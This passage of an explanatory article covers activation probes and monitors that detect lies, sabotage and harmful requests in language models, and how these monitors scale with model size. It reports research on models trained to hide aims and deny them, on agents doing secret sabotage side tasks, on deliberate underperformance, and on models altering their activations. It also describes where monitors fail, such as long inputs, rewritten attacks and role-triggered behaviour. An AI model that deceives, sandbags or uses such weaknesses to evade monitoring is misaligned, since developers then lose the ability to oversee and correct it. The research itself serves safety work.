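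The key experiment on the role of model size is to widen a model without adding layers. If wider models could do more reasoning without writing it out, and researchers could decode less of it, that would be evidence that added width helps to hide reasoning. If the ability to reason this way grew only with the number of layers, unread width would be a much less likely explanation.

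## How does growth affect monitors that read activations?

So far, probes have generally worked better on larger models, at least for detecting lies and sabotage that researchers instructed the models to carry out. But wider activations also make it easier to train a probe that fits its training examples perfectly and does no better than chance on new ones. The biggest practical problem is that dangerous exchanges are very rare, and this problem is much the same at every model size.

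### Training a probe

A linear probe has one weight for each coordinate of the activation h, plus a constant b called the bias:

score = w · h + b

To train one, a researcher collects texts labelled as, say, honest or deceptive, runs the model on them and records the activations at a chosen layer. The usual training method is logistic regression, which converts each score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also tests a simpler method, which sets w to the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one. In the toy model of words for "cat", the singular words average (0, 0.5, 0) and the plural ones (0, −0.5, 0). Subtracting the plural average from the singular one gives (0, 1, 0), the weights that separate the two groups.

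A label usually describes a whole exchange, but a monitor that can interrupt a response has to score each token as the model writes it. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless passage and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the monitor's estimated probability of danger towards 50% throughout that passage. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by averaging the scores over 16 consecutive tokens and giving the highest averages the most weight in training, so the harmless opening has very little effect.

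The probe raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the researcher picks the score that 1% of harmless examples exceed. Goldowsky-Dill and others reported catching at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) later corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

### Why a perfect fit can mean nothing

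A linear probe on a model of width d has d + 1 adjustable numbers. Suppose a researcher takes d + 1 activations and labels each one 1 or −1 by tossing a coin. Requiring every score to equal its label gives d + 1 linear equations with d + 1 unknowns. These have a solution whenever the points are in general position, which in two dimensions means that the three points are not on one line. The probe then classifies every example correctly, even though the labels are random.

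At a width of 8,192, a probe can fit any labelling of up to 8,193 activations in general position, so a perfect fit to 8,000 examples is uninformative without tests on other examples. At a width of 4,096, a perfect fit is guaranteed only up to 4,097 activations, but a probe can usually fit random labels until there are nearly twice as many examples as dimensions. It can fit a random labelling of 8,000 activations about 98% of the time at that width, and practically never at 2,048.

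Probes that read several layers at once have even more weights to fit. A linear probe on all 80 layers of Llama 3 70B would have 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 weights. By comparison, in *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled what they believe is the largest dataset of model falsehoods, with 163,016 conversations.

Low-variance directions contribute to the problem because a probe can put huge weights on tiny differences in them, even if nearly all the variance lies in a few dozen other directions. Researchers can penalise large weights during training, but this also makes it harder to find a real feature that has little variance.

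The test examples should also differ in kind from the training examples, so that a probe cannot score well just by detecting a format, as was possible with Donnelly and colleagues' reasoning puzzles.

### Probes in production

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed probes that the company has since deployed in Gemini. The hardest problem was long inputs, because a plain linear probe averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and all others score −1. The average is 0.1 in an input of 1,000 tokens but about −0.999 in an input of 900,000, so the probe would miss the harmful request in the longer input.

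Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this but creates many more chances for error. If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a misleading spike, about 59% of harmless inputs with 900,000 tokens will contain at least one. Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then takes the highest of these averages.

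| Detector | False alarms, ordinary short inputs | False alarms, ordinary long inputs | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Chosen probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the input | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

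These rates come from test sets, not live traffic. The chosen probe matched Gemini 2.5 Flash on short attacks at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but it missed twice as many attacks that developed over several turns. It also missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for Flash. Kramár and colleagues got the lowest overall error by using the probe for clear cases and sending the roughly 8% with intermediate scores to Flash. The error bars are wide enough that the exact ranking is uncertain.

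Anthropic's system for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also has two stages. A linear probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. In a month-long trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Those flags include any correct alarms, so the false-alarm rate can hardly have been higher than 0.05%.

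Nobody knows how many dangerous exchanges the trial missed, because the total is unknown. The evidence on detection comes from people paid to attack the system, who made about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI as a third company that has deployed activation probes as safeguards, but gives no detection or false-alarm rates for OpenAI's system.

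As models grow, probes use less compute relative to the models they monitor. A linear probe on every layer takes about 2 × layers × d operations per token, while running a dense model takes about two operations per parameter, or 24 × layers × d². The probe therefore adds about 1/(12d) to the model's compute, which is one part in 49,000 at a width of 4,096 and one in 98,000 at 8,192. A company can run such a probe on everything the model processes, which is rarely practical with a second large model.

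### Ten bad exchanges in a million

Suppose a probe catches 95% of bad exchanges and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. A company runs it on a million exchanges, of which ten are bad.

- **Catches:** 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, so typically nine or ten.
- **False alarms:** 999,990 × 0.01, or about 10,000.

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the company needs more than 800 hours to find nine or ten bad exchanges. The probe also has a 40% chance of missing at least one of the ten, which matters if a single exchange could do great harm.

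A second check helps a lot if its mistakes differ from the probe's. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the probe's, it reduces the 10,000 false alarms to about 100 and leaves nine catches. Real errors are not independent, but Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted attacks, their probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Reading activations may therefore add information that reading the text again would not.

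Without a second check, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.001% for false alarms to be no more common than catches. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.001%, a researcher would need to run the probe on about 300,000 harmless exchanges with no false alarms.

A larger model may be capable of more kinds of harm, and so require more probes. If a company runs 50 probes, each with an independent 1% false-alarm rate, about 40% of harmless exchanges will set off at least one. Keeping the overall rate near 1% would require a rate of about 0.02% for each probe, and the stricter thresholds would miss more harmful exchanges.

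### Are larger models easier to read?

Two studies from 2026 compared lie detectors across a wide range of open models, and both found that detection mostly improved with size or capability.

| Test | Models | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Lying on instruction (Cooney and colleagues) | 31 models, 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters | all four detectors better on more capable models |
| Hidden sabotage by agents (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | nine models from three families | all probes much worse on the smallest model of each family |
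| Politically motivated falsehoods (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | six models | AUROC at least 0.98 on all but the smallest |
| Denials instilled by training (Cooney and colleagues) | two base models, both with 27 billion parameters | no comparison of sizes |

Cooney and colleagues told models to lie about trivia they had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They tested four lie detectors: two activation probes, a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions, and a language model that read the written reasoning. The rank correlation between detection accuracy and the models' scores on a general capability index was 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that lies were always easier to detect in more capable models.

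Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to also do something else. After each action they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the answer, once as "No." and once as "Yes." The probe's score was the difference between its readings for the two answers, which cancels anything in the conversation that raises both readings equally.

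The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a bad action gets a higher score than a harmless one. On the largest models, most probes scored above 0.90, and the best reached 0.987 on one collection of tasks, slightly ahead of the best monitor that read only the agent's actions (0.977). The difference was larger with the threshold set for 1% false alarms. On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a monitor based on the large model Kimi K3. The researchers set each threshold on the same data they used to measure detection, so the detection rates may be somewhat too high for every detector.

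Simpler probes don't always match more complex ones on larger models. When Kimi K3 was the agent, an ensemble of linear probes, each reading one token at one layer, scored 0.89, while probes that combined many tokens and layers scored 0.98. On the other larger models, the designs' scores differed by at most 0.05.

Added width is one possible reason for the improvement, since a wider layer can hold the same features with less interference. But larger models are usually deeper and more capable too, and neither study separated these effects. A more likely reason is that more capable models are better at identifying what they have done. If a small model cannot detect that it has broken its instructions, a probe cannot read that judgement from its activations. Changing the wording of the follow-up question shifted a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by at most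 0.06 on Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more.

Neither result shows that a larger share of the activation is readable in larger models. A probe needs only one reliable signal, and that signal could become clearer even as the unexplained part of the activation grows.

### Lies that come from training

The improvement with capability may not extend to models that have learned to lie during training, which are closer to the real concern. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to pursue a hidden aim and deny it, such as inventing citations in answers about AI safety. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so chance is 0.50. For the probes and the probability-based classifier, the median fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. The method that reads the models' written reasoning still scored 0.82, partly because the researchers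 had used that reasoning to confirm what the models believed.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of these models and one of their own. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on two that concealed a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that underperformed in mathematics. They used more varied training data and trained a separate, more flexible probe for each model. They also kept only the lies that a monitor could confirm from the written reasoning, which may have removed the hardest cases. AUROC is also a more forgiving measure, because it doesn't depend on a threshold set in advance.

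A simpler method, comparing the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying a lie, did just as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. For these hidden aims, then, the activations added little to what the output scores already showed.

### A probe finds what it was trained to find

There may be no single direction for deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 linear probes and found that choosing the best one for each type of deception could raise AUROC by 0.108, while the best single probe for all types raised it by only 0.032. The first figure is an upper bound because the probes are chosen after seeing the results. *Caught in the Act* (2025) looks for multiple directions by training a probe, removing its direction from the activations, and training another on what is left. If probes still detect deception after many rounds,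 a monitor that reads one direction captures only part of the signal.

Broader training data is the most direct remedy. On the three largest models that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, probes kept improving as the training set grew from 3,000 to 153,000 examples, with no sign of levelling off. Tools that translate activations into words can also suggest dangers that nobody had thought to label. Neither remedy helps with a danger that is both missing from the training examples and hard to put into words, or with a feature that no linear probe can read.

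Anomaly detection needs no examples of the danger it is meant to catch. A researcher could take the remainder of each activation that a sparse autoencoder leaves unexplained, learn how it varies on ordinary traffic, and flag unusual cases. One standard measure of how unusual a remainder is rescales every direction to a variance of 1 and adds up the squared coordinates. If the remainder follows a normal distribution in d dimensions, this sum has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d).

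Added width makes such a detector less sensitive. Suppose something dangerous shifts the remainder along one unknown direction, and the threshold allows 1% false alarms. The shift has to be about 14.5 standard deviations at a width of 4,096, and 17.3 at 8,192, for a 50% chance of detection. A probe aligned with that direction would need a shift of only 2.3 standard deviations at either width. Not knowing the direction therefore raises the required shift far more than doubling the width does.

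Most unusual activations would be harmless, since a rare language or a new programming library could produce them. If a model deceived people all the time, its deception would not look unusual. Anomaly detection is best suited to choosing which exchanges to examine more closely.

### Uncertain labels

To label a model's statement as a lie, a researcher has to know what the model believes. A model trained to say that the sky is green might still believe it is blue, might have come to believe it is green, or might have learned to give that answer without believing it. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If a probe doesn't flag such a model's statement as a lie, the probe may be poor or the statement may not have been a lie.

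Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by asking the question without any pressure to lie. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then used a hint to push it towards a different answer. For training, they mostly avoided the problem by using statements that contradict something earlier in the conversation, so that the text alone determines the label. They estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong. That is probably accurate enough for training, but not for confirming a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

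Better labelling cannot fully remove the circularity in testing lie detectors. Confirming that a model is lying is itself a form of lie detection, as Cooney and colleagues point out, so every test set consists of lies that some method can already detect. Test sets may therefore leave out the lies that matter most, because no current method could confirm them.

Causal tests do not depend on labels in the same way. A researcher can change the activation along the probe's direction and check whether the model becomes more or less honest. If it does, the direction is probably more than a side effect of the topic or format. The change has to stay within the range the model normally produces, because a push along a dormant direction can also change behaviour.

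For some purposes it doesn't matter whether a probe detects lying or something that usually accompanies it. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several, from a strong hope, that the detectors will justify confident claims about what a model believes, such as the claim that, with at least 95% probability, it does not believe it has a particular goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far from achievable. Under the weak hope, an alarm from a detector is a reason to check behavioural evidence, such as the files an agent changed or what it does when researchers repeat the situation.

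### New situations

A threshold that worked in testing can fail because activations change with the situation. This happened to Google DeepMind's plain linear probe on long inputs. Hollinsworth and colleagues had a similar problem with long agent runs, where general questions caused too many false alarms. They switched to asking "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", which works only if the developer already suspects that kind of misbehaviour.

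A model's role can affect a probe's accuracy as much as the length of its input does. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers and to deny doing so. When the system prompt identified a business customer, their probe caught 94% of the false denials with 2% false alarms. When the prompt identified a free user, the model behaved normally, and the probe caught only 2% of the same denials. The model may not treat the aim as its own in that role. An audit that never triggers the harmful role could therefore miss it completely.

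The model might also alter its activations in ways that undermine the monitor. Kowalski and colleagues found that models can partly alter their activations when instructed to, and that the extent to which they can do so does not track parameter count.

Each new model needs a new probe, because a probe with 4,096 weights cannot be applied to activations with 8,192 coordinates, and the directions will also have changed. Developers can still reuse labelled text. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' work, models other than the monitored ones wrote almost all of the training conversations, and the probes still worked on actions the monitored agents chose. Developers can also reset thresholds on recent harmless traffic, which controls false alarms but does not show whether the probe still catches harmful cases.

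### METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning ones that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI models, assessed how far Anthropic's safeguards can be relied on. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training.

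The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review but did not do so.

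The verdict applies to monitoring as a whole, not to activation probes in particular. Anthropic's description of its internal monitoring also covers automated review after the fact, isolated test environments and classifiers that block actions. If the risk is low mainly because of what current models cannot do, each more capable model weakens that protection, and monitors will have to provide more of it. Anthropic's report lists as one limitation that the relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.
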